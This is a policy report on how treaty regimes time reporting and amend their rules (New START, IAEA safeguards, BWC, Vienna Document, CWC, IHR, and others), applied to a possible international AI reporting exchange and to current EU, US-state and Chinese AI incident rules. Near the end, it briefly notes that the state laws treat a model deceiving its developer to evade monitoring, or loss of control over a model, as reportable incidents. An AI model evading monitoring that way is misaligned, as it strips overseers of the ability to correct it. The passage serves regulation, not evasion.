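The New Strategic Arms Reduction Treaty (New START) limited the United States and Russia to 1,550 deployed nuclear warheads each. Reporting under the treaty was nearly continuous but still relied on full statements at fixed dates. Twice a year, each side gave the other complete data, including its total of deployed warheads and the number on the missiles at each inspectable base. The data were due within 30 days after the end of each six-month period, according to the U.S. State Department's *Report to Congress on Implementation of the New START Treaty* (2025).

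Between exchanges, each side notified the other of changes within five days. A model form from the U.S. Defense Department has fields for the type of missile or launcher, the location's name and coordinates, each item's unique identifier, the change in number, the new total and the date. Each side also had to report some movements, such as a heavy bomber leaving its home country for more than 24 hours.

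Rose Gottemoeller, the American official in charge of arms control, announced in August 2011 that the two sides had exchanged more than 1,000 notices in the treaty's first six months, according to the Arms Control Association. By January 2012 the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation put the total at 1,800, or about 160 a month. At that pace the total would have reached roughly 23,000 after twelve years. The State Department had counted more than 25,000 by early 2023.

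Meanwhile the totals hardly changed. *New START data as of March 2023* (2023) lists 1,419 American warheads and 662 deployed missiles and bombers, compared with 1,420 and 659 six months earlier. The notices let each side follow individual missiles in and out of storage and maintenance, which the totals did not show. A missile's warheads leave service with it, so the notices also helped to estimate changes in the warhead count between full statements.

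Russia's president, Vladimir Putin, announced on 21 February 2023 that Russia was suspending the treaty. ExchangeMonitor's *US still waiting for Russia to explain what Moscow's suspension* (2023) cites an American official, Mallory Stewart, as saying that notices arrived as late as 27 February. They stopped the next day, when the suspension became official. Russia also withheld the full data due as of 1 March. The United States responded by withholding its own update, although it published its totals. On 1 June it stopped sending notifications too.

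Six-month data exchanges and five-day notices did not prevent the suspension. It was a political decision, and it ended both kinds of report because they depended on the same treaty. Two older, narrower duties survived. In June 2023, the U.S. State Department (2023) committed to keep notifying Russia of ballistic missile launches under a 1988 agreement and of major strategic exercises under a 1989 one. The Russian news agency TASS describes an understanding that both sides would continue. A missile launch mistaken for an attack could be catastrophic for both sides, so each had a reason to send these notices even as relations collapsed. An agreement to report dangerous AI incidents might survive a dispute in the same way if states kept it legally separate from a wider exchange of data on models.

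In its 2025 report, the State Department had high confidence that Russia had undertaken no large-scale activity above the treaty's limits in 2024. But Russia had been close to the limit of 1,550 warheads at its last update, and it may have exceeded that limit by a small number for part of the year. The department could no longer tell, because without the six-monthly figures it lacked a "Treaty baseline". It acknowledged that resumed declarations and inspections would still have left some doubt. On this evidence, satellites and other intelligence could rule out a large breach, but detecting a small one required declarations. Governments can see much less of a frontier model from outside than of a missile base, so losing declarations about AI would probably matter more.

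New START expired on 5 February 2026. Putin had offered in September 2025 to keep to its limits informally for another year, but the United States never formally answered (Liang 2026, *New START Expires As U.S. Urges 'Modernized' Treaty*). Six days after the expiry, Russia's foreign minister told parliament that Russia would respect the limits for as long as the United States did. By then, the latest Russian warhead figures the United States had were 41 months old, dating from 1 September 2022.

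### Nuclear material and the choice of trigger

Under the IAEA's standard safeguards agreement, published in 1972, a state divides its plants into accounting areas and reports every change in the nuclear material each one holds. It must send the report within 30 days of the end of the month in which the change happened. After each physical stocktaking, the state has 30 days to send a balance that compares its records with the material present. If an unusual incident suggests that material may have gone missing, the state must send a special report without delay.

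Under the monthly rule, a state that moves plutonium on 1 March may report it as late as 30 April, 60 days later. That is twice the agency's one-month timeliness goal for fresh weapon-usable material, so the agency has to meet that goal with inspections.

Since 1997, states have also been able to accept an Additional Protocol, which widens their declarations to nuclear research that uses no nuclear material, the buildings on each site, uranium mines and plans for the next ten years. Because these change slowly, the protocol requires only an annual update, due by 15 May and covering the previous calendar year. Counted from the end of that year, the information is four and a half months old when it arrives and sixteen and a half months old when the next update replaces it, a month more than for a BWC return. States report exports of specialised equipment quarterly, within 60 days, probably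 because a shipment can change another country's abilities.

For new plants, the event that triggers reporting has mattered more than the length of the deadline. Under the 1976 rule, a state normally sent the design of a new plant at least 180 days before nuclear material first arrived. Building an enrichment plant takes years, so a state could wait until the plant was almost finished before reporting it. In 1992, after inspectors discovered a secret weapons programme in Iraq, the agency's board changed the rule so that states had to report a new plant when they decided to build it.

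Iran accepted the new rule in 2003. In March 2007 it declared that it was going back to the old one, and the agency replied that a state could not do so alone. In September 2009 Iran told the agency that it was building a second enrichment plant at Fordow, near Qom. According to Iran, as cited in the IAEA's November 2009 report, construction had begun in the second half of 2007. Iran was therefore about two years late under the new rule, but on time under the old one because no nuclear material had arrived.

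Filing more often would have made no difference to that dispute, because under the old trigger Iran could have filed a form every week that omitted Fordow and still defended each one as correct. States setting up an AI exchange would also have to choose a trigger. If they owed a notice only when a company released a model, a developer could train a powerful system and use it internally for months before its government had anything to report. A notice owed at the start of a large training run would come much earlier, but it could include less about what the model would be able to do.

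### Thin returns under the Biological Weapons Convention

The BWC returns have the lowest participation of the exchanges discussed here. Shearer and colleagues report that no more than half of the parties submitted returns in any year before 2021. In 2023, 104 of about 185 parties submitted them, the first time the number passed 100. Nearly half of the parties still do not take part regularly.

The total of 104 returns may include some submitted after the 15 April deadline, which the system accepts. Some may also be incomplete, because parties do not have to fill in every form. Japan has led a proposal that newcomers start with a single form and add others over the years. Only 31 of the returns, from about one in six of all parties, were public. Outside researchers, who might have the time to compare the forms, cannot see the rest.

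To find out why, Shearer and colleagues interviewed people who write, read or study the returns. Between May 2023 and January 2024 they held 37 interviews with 53 people from 24 countries, 38 of whom worked on or with national delegations and 15 of whom were independent experts. The interviewers followed a common guide but let conversations move beyond it, and promised not to attribute remarks. Four researchers then labelled the interviews with 73 codes for things such as topics and attitudes, and counted how often each code appeared and which ones appeared together. They gave priority to themes found in at least ten interviews or raised much more often by one group than the other.

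The sample is clearly biased. The team chose people for their expertise and invited more than 160 individuals and offices in 87 countries, and eleven states declined. Officials who agree to discuss these forms at length probably take them more seriously than those who never file. The researchers warn that their counts describe the interviews and can't be generalized to all the parties. The study is a better guide to what kinds of problems occur than to how common each one is.

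Interviewees disagreed about whether states have a duty to file. The parties called the returns "politically binding" in 1986, which some delegations read as an obligation and others as encouragement. Another obstacle is finding out who in the country does relevant work, which takes the most effort the first time. States that get past that stage tend to carry on. Of the 128 parties that filed their first return in 2020 or earlier, 88 filed in at least half of the following years. Excluding the states that have filed consistently since the first five years, the figure is 54 out of 90. The study recommends help with first returns, but these numbers do not prove that such help would create a habit, because the states that start may simply be the ones with capable ministries.

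Interviewees suspected some states of deliberate omissions. They also described honest errors, such as those caused by different ideas of what counts as biological defence. Several delegations edit the previous year's return rather than write a new one, which saves work but can leave an old mistake in place for years if nobody rereads the entry.

Nobody is responsible for catching such mistakes. The support unit in Geneva publishes participation figures but has neither the staff nor the mandate to study what the returns contain. Each party reads the returns itself, and even wealthy governments concentrate on those from neighbours or states they suspect. A few delegations mentioned following up privately with the state concerned. Several interviewees wanted a friendly way to ask questions without making a formal accusation, but some feared that even this would deter states from filing.

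More frequent returns might, in principle, help with outbreaks. But several interviewees pointed out that disease-alert services and agency websites already publish such news sooner than the yearly form, and states must separately report serious outbreaks to the World Health Organization. A shorter interval would do little about the other problems and could reduce participation, since interviewees consistently warned that any increase in effort risked fewer returns. Paying someone to read the existing returns and ask about oddities would probably add more than a second filing each year.

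The forms are also outdated, as the parties have made no substantive change to them since 2011. Interviewees noted that much high-consequence research now takes place in laboratories below the highest biosafety level, which the forms may miss, and that work that once needed a large plant can now be done in a small one. Floor area and staff numbers are therefore weaker signs of a military programme than they were in 1987, and even accurate monthly reports of them could leave readers knowing no more about the research that worries them.

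### What silence means

When no event-triggered report arrives, how much a reader should worry depends on how often events happen and how reliably the state reports them. Let *p* be the chance that a reportable event happened in some period, and *r* the chance that the state reports an event if there is one. Silence arises in two ways. Either there was no event, with probability 1 − *p*, or there was one and the state kept quiet, with probability *p*(1 − *r*). So

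chance of an event, given silence = p(1 − r) / (1 − pr)

Suppose there is a 20% chance that a reportable event occurred in a state. If the state reports nine in ten such events, hearing nothing lowers that chance to about 2%. If it reports half of them, the chance falls to 11%, and if it never reports, the chance stays at 20%. Other governments usually don't know how often the state reports, so the same silence can reassure one and alarm another.

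A null return works mainly by raising *r*. An official who has to sign one may check first and find an event that the ministry had overlooked, and some officials who would fail to send a notice will not sign a false statement. If the requirement brings out half of the events that would otherwise go unreported, a reporting rate of 50% becomes 75%. In the example, the chance that a null return hides an event is then about 6%, compared with 11% for silence. These figures are invented, but they show how the gain depends on getting people to check, since *r* does not change if officials tick a box out of habit.

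Several agreements already use nil reports. A state with an Additional Protocol must say so in its yearly update if nothing has changed. START I, the 1991 predecessor of New START, let a party replace some annexes of its six-monthly data with a statement that nothing in them had changed. The BWC forms have a tick-box for this, and the Vienna exchange expects a message even from states without armed forces. In December 2008 the American diplomats had received nil reports from Iceland and Canada and were still waiting for those of Andorra, Liechtenstein, Monaco, San Marino and the Holy See.

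A null return is a report stating that a state has nothing to declare, and a missing one is a warning sign only if most states file on time. About 80 parties to the Biological Weapons Convention filed nothing in 2023, too many for readers to treat them all as suspects. If states adopted null returns for AI, they would need a way to follow up on late ones from the start, or a missing return would soon stop being a useful warning.

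The OSCE has had a procedure for late submissions since 2002, set out in its *Mécanisme d'avertissement et de rappel révisé* (2002). Two months before a deadline, its conflict prevention centre reminds every state what it must submit. A state that misses the deadline has two weeks to explain in writing and name a new date. If it does not, the chair sends a reminder letter and tells the assembled delegations. After four more weeks without an explanation, at least six weeks after the deadline, the chair contacts the state directly to ask what is preventing it from reporting and whether it needs help. Russia's letter of January 2023 came 32 days after the deadline, 18 days later than an explanation was due, and gave a refusal instead of the required new date.

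Almost every deadline on the procedure's list is a calendar date, such as 15 December for the data on forces. The centre can remind a state about those dates, but not about an exercise that only that state knows is coming. The OSCE's main way of dealing with missing reports therefore doesn't cover duties triggered by events, which is a practical reason to pair those duties with fixed dates.

Periodic baselines let the other side check a state's notices by arithmetic. If a state declares 100 launchers in March, then sends notices that add four and remove six, its September total should be 98. If it declares 95, three removals went unreported or one of the totals is wrong, and the other side knows what to ask about. The IAEA similarly compares accounting records with a physical stocktaking and calls any difference "material unaccounted for". The check requires both kinds of report, because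 notices alone provide no total to test, and with a yearly baseline alone the other side can't tell an unexplained drop from a routine one.

Checking a state's notices against its totals works for things that states can count and identify individually, such as launchers, large computing sites or models above a compute threshold. It would be much less useful for a list of what a model can do. A state can also pass the check by lying consistently in both. New START dealt with that by allowing up to ten inspections a year at bases for deployed missiles and bombers. At a missile base, the hosts declared how many warheads each deployed missile carried, and the inspectors picked one missile and counted its warheads.

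## How long treaties take to change what must be reported

Several of the failures in the previous section came from the list of what states had to report. Russia left out a vehicle because it disputed the category, and Iran could build at Fordow for two years before the old trigger obliged it to report anything. To fix such faults, states must agree on a new text, which must then become binding on each of them. Either step can take years.

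### The Vienna Document since 1990

The OSCE states adopted editions of the Vienna Document on 17 November 1990, 4 March 1992, 28 November 1994 and 16 November 1999, and in late November 2011. The intervals between them were about 16, 33, 60 and 144 months. The 2011 edition is still the latest, 15 years later.

This delay comes from reaching consensus among all the participating states. No parliament has to ratify a change, and it normally takes effect on the day states adopt it.

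The 2011 edition ended an 11-year deadlock, but the OSCE's own account lists mostly modest improvements. States standardised the accuracy of the coordinates they give for their units and drew up a list of topics for commanders' briefings to inspectors. They also asked inspectors to take account of the host's public holidays. The thresholds for announcing exercises, already too high for Europe's smaller armies, stayed at their 1992 levels. About eighteen proposals were still pending, including lower thresholds and notice of large forces in transit.

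To prevent another long gap, the states committed in the 2011 edition to reissuing the document at least every five years, so the first new edition was due in 2016. In *Progress on modernizing the Vienna Document* (2017), the OSCE explained the need for a new edition by pointing to drones, smaller forces with more powerful weapons, and the lack of any procedure for establishing the facts after a dangerous military incident.

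There was no new edition of the Vienna Document. Shakirov (2019), in *Vienna Document Update Awaiting Better Days*, explains that Russia would not discuss modernisation unless NATO gave up its policy of containment, and that it later tied the subject to wider talks on conventional forces. Western governments wanted lower thresholds and rules for surprise exercises. Both changes would have constrained Russia, which called exercises without warning or kept them just below the size that required it to invite observers. In December 2018, ministers meeting in Milan could not even adopt a decision that mentioned the need for an update.

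The five-year clause failed because the old text stayed in force when states missed the date, so a government that preferred it lost nothing by refusing to change it. If the old text had expired instead, that government would have lost something by refusing, but the states might have ended up with no agreement at all. The states still reached consensus on small matters, such as the electronic filing decision of November 2022.

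### The biological weapons forms

The BWC parties drew up their first forms quickly. They agreed on the principle of a yearly exchange in September 1986 and left the details to a meeting of experts. According to the BWC Implementation Support Unit's *History and operation of the confidence-building measures* (2022), representatives of 39 states finished the forms seven months later, by 15 April 1987, and the first returns were due that October.

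In September 1991, the parties added measures on legislation, past weapons programmes and vaccine plants, along with the tick-box for having nothing new to declare. The forms did not change again until December 2011, 20 years later. The 1996 conference made no changes to them, possibly because states were then negotiating a binding protocol that would have included stronger transparency measures. Those negotiations stopped in 2001, and the review conference that began that year ended without a final declaration. In 2006 several states proposed new forms, but the conference agreed only on procedures, such as electronic filing and reminders.

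States tried again between 2018 and 2020, when they submitted ten working papers on the forms. Some proposed small changes, such as clarifying that the question on biological defence covers civilian as well as military programmes, or extending the vaccine form to facilities whose products only a foreign authority has licensed. The meetings reached no consensus on any outcome.

The latest attempt is by a Working Group that the parties set up in December 2022 to strengthen the whole convention. Like the conferences, it decides by consensus. In October 2025, the BWC Working Group's *Draft final report of the Working Group* (2025) proposed that the next review conference start a review of the forms, and that states repeat the review once in every five-year cycle. Two months later, the parties' annual meeting could not agree on its programme of work or rules of procedure. The BWC Meeting of States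 Parties' *Draft report of the 2025 Meeting of States Parties* (2025) shows that the meeting adopted its report on the first of three planned days.

In August 2026 the Working Group met again for a week. According to CBW Events' *The Ninth Session of the BWC Working Group* (2026), Russia pressed for language to ensure that states would consider earlier proposals, including its own on military laboratories abroad. Peru led a small group to find a compromise. On the last day, Iran and the United States asked for more time, as did Australia, because its delegation was too small to sit in every room. That afternoon Australia sent word that it could accept the text. The United Nations transcript records the approval of paragraph 13.

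That agreement is provisional, because no part of the report is final until states accept all of it. By the chair's figures, they had agreed, formally or informally, on 93.5% of the text, with one week of negotiation left, from 7 to 11 December 2026. The chair had warned in August that if the 2027 review conference only began new processes, some decisions might have to wait for the next one, in 2032. New forms adopted then would come 21 years after the last ones.

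New concerns had emerged in the meantime. The session's programme (UNODA, 2026) lists a briefing for delegates on AI and biological risk by staff of OpenAI, Anthropic and the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory. Another side event considered whether the forms could track research on mirror biology, which aims to build molecules and perhaps organisms that are mirror images of natural ones. If AI capability doubles every four months, as the earlier estimates suggest, it doubles fifteen times in the five years between review conferences.

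### Listing a nerve agent after Salisbury

The Chemical Weapons Convention has a faster way to change what states must report. The convention bans any toxic chemical made or kept as a weapon, whether or not its annex names it. The annex lists the chemicals that states must declare and open to inspection by the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW). Schedule 1 of the annex covers nerve agents and other chemicals with little peaceful use.

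To amend the convention itself, states need a conference at which nobody votes against the change, and then every state that voted in favour must ratify it. To change the list of chemicals, they can use a simplified procedure with fixed deadlines:

1. A party sends its proposal to the OPCW's director-general, who has 60 days to evaluate the consequences.
2. The Executive Council, on which 41 states sit, makes a recommendation within 90 days of receiving the proposal.
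3. If the Council recommends the change and no party objects within the next 90 days, the parties have approved it.
4. If any party objects, the yearly conference of all parties decides, by a two-thirds majority if it cannot reach consensus.
5. The change binds every party 180 days after the director-general announces the approval, without ratification.

If each body uses all its time and nobody objects, the procedure takes 360 days.

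On 4 March 2018, a Novichok nerve agent poisoned Sergei Skripal, a former Russian intelligence officer, and his daughter Yulia in Salisbury, England. The agent was not on the Chemical Weapons Convention's schedules. On 16 October 2018, the United States, Canada and the Netherlands proposed adding two families of Novichok chemicals. A family covers all compounds with the same basic structure, so a laboratory could not avoid the schedules by swapping a small side chain.

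The Council recommended the proposal on 14 January 2019, the ninetieth day. Britain blamed Russia for the attack, and Russia denied responsibility. Russia objected to the proposal, so it went to the conference. On 27 November 2019 the conference adopted it together with a Russian proposal that added other chemicals. Both changes took effect on 7 June 2020, the first revision of the schedules since the convention entered into force in 1997.

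That was 27 months after the attack and almost 20 after the proposal. Russia's objection delayed the change by about eight months, since it would otherwise have taken effect around October 2019. Russia's refusal has also blocked new thresholds under the Vienna Document for well over a decade. Unlike a refusal under the Vienna Document, an objection to a change in the chemical list leads to a vote.

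The count could also fairly start in 2008, when Vil Mirzayanov, a chemist who had worked in the Soviet programme, published chemical structures. He had made the programme's existence public in the early 1990s. The OPCW's scientific advisers later said they had too little information to judge the matter. By this count the change took twelve years, because no state made a proposal until someone had used the poison. The procedure's deadlines speed up the response only after a state has made a proposal.

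### Ozone limits and ship safety

The Montreal Protocol, the 1987 treaty on chemicals that damage the ozone layer, has one procedure for tightening the timetable for a chemical it already covers and another for adding a new chemical. For the first, called an adjustment, the secretariat circulates the proposal at least six months before a meeting. If the parties cannot reach consensus there, a two-thirds vote is enough, provided it includes majorities of both the developing and the developed countries present and voting. Six months after the treaty's depositary circulates the adjustment, it binds every party, including those that voted against it. Adding a chemical requires an amendment, which binds only the states that ratify it.

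The parties used both procedures in London on 29 June 1990. They adopted an adjustment that replaced the planned halving of the main chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) with a complete phase-out by 2000, and an amendment that added other chemicals, including carbon tetrachloride. The adjustment took effect on 7 March 1991, a little over eight months later. The amendment took effect on 10 August 1992, after more than 25 months, and at first only for the countries that had ratified it.

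The whole process took about three years, counting from March 1988, when an international panel reported that CFCs were largely responsible for the Antarctic ozone hole. A quantity that doubles every four months grows fourfold in eight months and more than 500-fold in three years. An AI agreement on this model could change a compute threshold fairly quickly, but requiring a new kind of report would take the slower route.

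The International Maritime Organization (IMO), the United Nations agency for shipping, reached a similar answer after its earlier amendment procedure failed. Its members amended the 1960 convention on safety at sea several times between 1966 and 1973, but two thirds of the parties had to formally accept each amendment before it could take effect. Too few did, and none of those amendments entered into force.

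The 1974 version of the convention introduced tacit acceptance, under which a change takes effect unless enough states object by a deadline. Two thirds of the parties present and voting in the IMO's safety committee must first adopt the amendment. It is then accepted unless, within a set period of at least a year, more than a third of all parties object, or parties with at least half of the world's merchant tonnage do. It enters into force six months after that period ends.

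After the attacks of 11 September 2001, governments wanted security rules for ships and ports. They adopted a code on 12 December 2002, and it took effect on 1 July 2004, 34 months after the attacks and 19 months after adoption.

A later amendment changed reporting itself by requiring ships on international voyages to transmit their identity, position and the time automatically, normally every six hours. This is as close to continuous reporting as any regime in this section comes. The 2002 conference asked for such a system, governments negotiated until May 2006, and the amendment entered into force on 1 January 2008. Ships had to start transmitting from the end of 2008. Tacit acceptance kept the wait between adoption and entry into force below 20 months, but the negotiation, which had no deadline, took twice as long.

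Shipowners and national administrations found it hard to keep up with frequent amendments, so the IMO now normally brings changes to this convention into force only once every four years, except for urgent ones. Ships last for decades and are expensive to refit. Companies that release a new AI model every few months could probably adapt to new rules faster, but the officials who collect their reports might not.

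### Yearly revision at Wassenaar

The 42 states in the Wassenaar Arrangement, which is not a treaty, keep common lists of weapons and of goods with both civilian and military uses. Members control exports of the listed items under their own laws, and the lists also determine what they report to one another about exports. Experts discuss proposed changes to the lists during the year, and the members adopt changes by consensus every December.

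For much of its history, the Wassenaar Arrangement revised its export control list every year by consensus, including a threshold for computers. The list covers computers above a certain speed, measured in weighted teraFLOPS, or trillions of operations a second adjusted for the type of processor. Members repeatedly raised the limit, from 0.75 in 2006 to 70 by the early 2020s, to keep ordinary commercial machines off the list. That is a 93-fold rise in about fifteen years. A quantity that doubled every four months would grow as much in just over two years.

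The members had more trouble defining software than speed. In December 2013 they agreed to control "intrusion software", meaning tools for breaking into computers. The European Union put the rule into force about a year later. When the United States published its draft in May 2015, security researchers protested that the wording would also cover the tools and information they exchange to fix flaws. The members narrowed the text in December 2017, and the American rule took effect in March 2022, more than eight years after the 2013 agreement.

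Russia is also a member and can veto changes to the lists. After its full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022, it was the main target of other members' export controls, and important proposals no longer gained consensus. Quantum computers are the clearest case. Between 2023 and 2024, Spain, France, Britain, Canada and the United States, among others, wrote nearly identical controls on them into national law, starting at 34 quantum bits. The American rule waived licences for trade with countries that had adopted the same controls. The European Union added similar items to its common list in 2025.

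Governments that agreed with one another could therefore still act together within about two years, but only without Russia. Members also do not have to report to each other on goods that are not on the common list. A group of willing states may be enough to restrict exports, but a confidence-building measure loses much of its purpose if the rival does not take part.

### Replacing a list of diseases with a test

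The International Health Regulations, under which countries warn the World Health Organization (WHO) of dangerous outbreaks, once relied on a list of diseases that states gave up keeping current. The 1969 version covered six diseases, and by 1981 only cholera, plague and yellow fever were left. Governments had no duty under the regulations to report an outbreak of Ebola or of a previously unknown disease.

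WHO's members asked for a revision of the International Health Regulations in May 1995. They adopted it ten years later, after SARS had spread from southern China. The first cases there date from November 2002, but WHO did not receive an official report until 11 February 2003. The revised regulations entered into force on 15 June 2007, just over 12 years after the request.

The International Health Regulations list four diseases that governments must always report, which are smallpox, polio caused by wild poliovirus, human influenza of a new subtype, and SARS. For any other event, officials ask whether its impact on public health is serious, whether it is unusual or unexpected, whether there is a significant risk that it will spread internationally, and whether there is a significant risk of restrictions on travel or trade. If the answer to any two is yes, the government must notify WHO within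 24 hours of completing its assessment, even if the cause is unknown. WHO can also ask about outbreaks it hears of from other sources, and the government must then send a first reply within 24 hours.

The duty to notify WHO worked well in April 2009. American laboratories identified a first case of a new influenza virus on 15 April and a second on 17 April, and the United States notified WHO on 18 April. New influenza subtypes were on the short list, so officials had little to decide.

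The Wuhan outbreak was a harder case. Doctors there noticed a cluster of unexplained pneumonia in late December 2019. On 31 December, WHO's office in China found a public notice from the city's health commission, and on 1 January 2020 WHO asked the Chinese authorities for information. It received its first official details on 3 January, later than the 24 hours allowed. Chinese authorities did not publicly confirm that the virus spread between people until 20 January. The cluster was serious and plainly unusual, so a strict reading of the questions called for an immediate report, but the government answering them stood to lose from a yes.

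Slow reporting was only part of the problem, because a notice within 24 hours gains little if the countries receiving it take a month to act. WHO declared an international emergency on 30 January, a week after its advisory committee split over whether to do so. The independent panel that later reviewed the response found that many countries then waited through February to see what would happen.

The regulations are easier to amend than most treaties because a change binds every country that does not reject it by a deadline. In May 2022, members shortened the wait before a change takes effect from 24 months to 12, and the time for rejecting it from 18 months to 10. In June 2024, they agreed on wider amendments that created a higher alert level, called a pandemic emergency, and a committee of states to promote compliance. They kept the four questions and the 24-hour deadline. The amendments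 took effect for most members on 19 September 2025, 68 months after the emergency of January 2020. The United States had rejected them in July 2025.

A new treaty has taken longer still. WHO's members adopted a Pandemic Agreement in May 2025, but countries cannot sign it until they finish an annex on sharing dangerous pathogens and the vaccines developed from them. Africa Global Village's *WHO Member States agree to extend negotiations* (2026) reports that the negotiators asked to extend talks on the annex to May 2027. A seventh round of talks ended in July without a breakthrough, according to BSS's *Pandemic treaty talks roll on into September* (2026).

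### Where the time goes

An agreement needs both majority voting and objection deadlines to change its rules quickly. Before 1974, IMO members could adopt safety rules by a vote, but the rules then needed ratifications that never came. The OSCE states need no ratification but must all agree, and they have failed to update their rules for just as long. The regimes that revise their rules most reliably let a large majority decide and treat silence by the deadline as acceptance.

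An AI agreement with the same rules might not change as quickly. Governments accepted majority decisions on CFCs partly because industry was developing substitutes, and on ship safety because nearly all of them gain from safe ships. They are less likely to let a majority decide what they must disclose about their most capable AI models. Consensus can also produce a revision every year when members want roughly the same thing, as it did in Wassenaar's better years. But it cannot survive a serious quarrel, which is when a confidence-building measure matters most.

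Even the quick chemical weapons procedure takes up to a year when there are no objections. An AI measure that doubles every four months would grow eightfold in a year. A number written into an AI reporting category would probably be out of date when it took effect, unless the text tied it to a changing measure, such as the size of the previous year's largest training run.

Broad criteria do not have to keep up with technology, because an unusual event stays unusual whatever the technology. However, the reporting government applies them first and can find reasons to wait. The health regulations reduce this problem with a short list of cases that governments must always report, and by letting WHO question a government on the basis of outside reports. The chemical convention also combines a general ban with a specific list. States could do the same for AI, with a few events they must always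 report and a general test for the rest, but the record of 2020 suggests that governments would apply the general test least reliably to the events that embarrassed them most.

Each period in the table starts from the event or document that made the need for change clear. The choice of starting point is a judgement in every row. The last column gives the number of four-month doublings in the same period.

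| Regime and change | Who decides | Voting rule | Months from need to rule in force | Months after adoption | Doublings |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vienna Document: lower exercise thresholds, from 2011 | All 57 participating states | Consensus | 180, unfinished | None needed | 45 |
| BWC forms: clarifications, from 2018 | Review conference every five years | Consensus | About 100, unfinished | None needed | 25 |
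| Chemical schedules: Novichok agents, from 2018 | Executive Council, then the conference if anyone objects | No objection, or two thirds | 27 | 6 | 7 |
| Montreal Protocol: CFC phase-out, from 1988 | Meeting of the parties | Two thirds, with majorities of both country groups (present rule) | 36 | 8 | 9 |
| Safety at sea: security code, from 2001 | IMO member governments | Two thirds, then tacit acceptance | 34 | 19 | 8 |
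| Wassenaar: narrower software control, from 2015 | 42 members, then national law | Consensus | 82 (United States) | 51 | 20 |
| Health regulations: test for any event, from 1995 | World Health Assembly | Adoption, then opt-out | 145 | 25 | 36 |
| Health regulations: amendments after COVID-19, from 2020 | World Health Assembly | Adoption, then opt-out | 68 | 16 | 17 |

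## Reporting intervals and deadlines in AI rules already in force

Since 2025, AI companies have had to report to some governments on much shorter deadlines than states set for reporting to one another. In California, a developer must alert the authorities within 24 hours of learning that its frontier model has caused an incident that puts lives in imminent danger. Large developers also send the state a summary of the risks from using their own models internally, normally every three months. No government has to pass these reports to another, but a government can tell other states only what it knows, and much of what it knows about frontier models will come from reports like these.

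### What companies must report, and when

The European Union's AI Act has extra rules for general-purpose models with "systemic risk", which by default include any model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP. Most of the detail is in the European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025), which independent experts drafted and companies may follow to show that they comply. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025), the rules have applied to newly released models since 2 August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until a year later.

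In the United States, the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (SB 53, 2025) came first. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* and the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) use nearly the same definitions. All three apply to models trained with more than 10^26 FLOP, and their heavier duties apply only to developers with yearly revenue above $500 million.

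In China, companies whose online services can sway public opinion have had to file details of their algorithms with the internet regulator since March 2022. A 2023 measure extended this duty to generative AI and added a security assessment. The newest deadlines, in force since 1 November 2025, are for reporting cybersecurity incidents and apply to any company that runs a network, whether or not it uses AI.

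| Rules | In force | New model or service | Regular reports | Incidents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act and Code of Practice | Since August 2025, enforceable since August 2026 | Notice within 2 weeks of passing the threshold, or of knowing that the model will; safety report before release | New safety report at least every 6 months for a company's most capable models, with exceptions | 2, 5, 10 or 15 days, by type |
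| California | Since January 2026 | Public report by the day of release | Internal-use risks every 3 months, or on the developer's own schedule | 15 days; 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger |
| New York | From 1 January 2027 | Public report by the day of release | Internal-use risks every 3 months, or as agreed; company details every 2 years | 72 hours; 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger |
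| Illinois | From 1 January 2027, safety frameworks and audits from 2028 | Public report by the day of release | Internal-use risks every 3 months, or as agreed; company details and an independent audit every year | 72 hours; 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger |
| China | Since 2022, 2023 and 2025 | Security assessment; algorithm filing within 10 working days of starting the service | Changes to filed details within 10 working days | 1 hour for operators of critical infrastructure; 4 hours for others |

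The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice sets reporting deadlines by type of harm. Providers have two days to report serious disruption of critical infrastructure, according to ALLAI's *GPAI COP Policy Analysis* (2025), and five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach, according to BCLP's *The EU's General Purpose AI Code of Practice*. They have ten days to report a death and fifteen to report other serious harm to health, rights, property or the environment. The deadline for a death is longer than for a breach, even though a death is graver, probably because officials can still limit a breach that is under way. The IAEA's timeliness goals for nuclear material are based on similar reasoning.

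The gap between state deadlines may be smaller in practice than on paper, because each reporting period starts at a different point. Suppose an engineer sees suspicious behaviour on day 0, on day 3 the company has good reason to believe that an incident occurred, and on day 14 it confirms this. In Illinois the report is due on day 6. New York counts 72 hours from determining that an incident occurred or from learning enough to believe so, which makes the deadline day 6 or, on a generous reading, day 17. California counts 15 days from "discovering" the incident, so the report is due on day 18 or day 29, depending on what counts as discovery. The California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee's analysis of the bill described the period as 15 days from the incident itself, which could be much earlier.

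The definition of an incident may matter more than the deadline. In all three states, it covers harm from a catastrophic event, meaning one that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes over $1 billion in damage. It also covers theft of a model's weights (the numbers learned in training that make up the model) or loss of control over a model, but only if someone dies or is injured. The only type of incident that requires no harm is a model deceiving its developer to get around monitoring, which counts if it happens outside a test and materially raises the risk of catastrophe.

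A foreign intelligence service could therefore copy the weights of a leading American model without triggering a report in any of the three states, as long as nobody was hurt. Under the European Code, the same theft is a serious cybersecurity breach, and the company has five days to report it. An exchange between countries that used the American definitions would leave out an event that would interest a rival government more than almost any other.

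Latham & Watkins' *EU AI Act GPAI Model Obligations in Force* notes that the Code leaves open the criteria for reporting serious incidents. Draft guidance on incident reports from the European Commission (2025) dealt with a separate part of the Act, on high-risk systems such as software that screens job applicants. Developers of the largest models therefore had reporting deadlines measured in days before the criteria for what to report were settled.

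### Which facts go on which schedule

New York and Illinois require large developers to file a disclosure statement listing information that changes slowly: their names, addresses, main owners and three contact people. Developers must renew the statement every two years in New York and every year in Illinois, or sooner if the model changes owner or the information materially changes. All three states require developers to review their safety frameworks, the documents that describe how they manage catastrophic risk, at least yearly and to publish any material change within 30 days. Both requirements combine a baseline declaration with notifications triggered by specific events, as most treaty regimes do.

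The public mostly learns about new models at release. The state laws require a developer to publish a report when it makes a model available to outsiders, other than those only helping to develop or test it. A company that keeps a model for its own use does not have to publish a report. The quarterly risk summaries are meant to cover this internal use, but developers send them to a state office in confidence.

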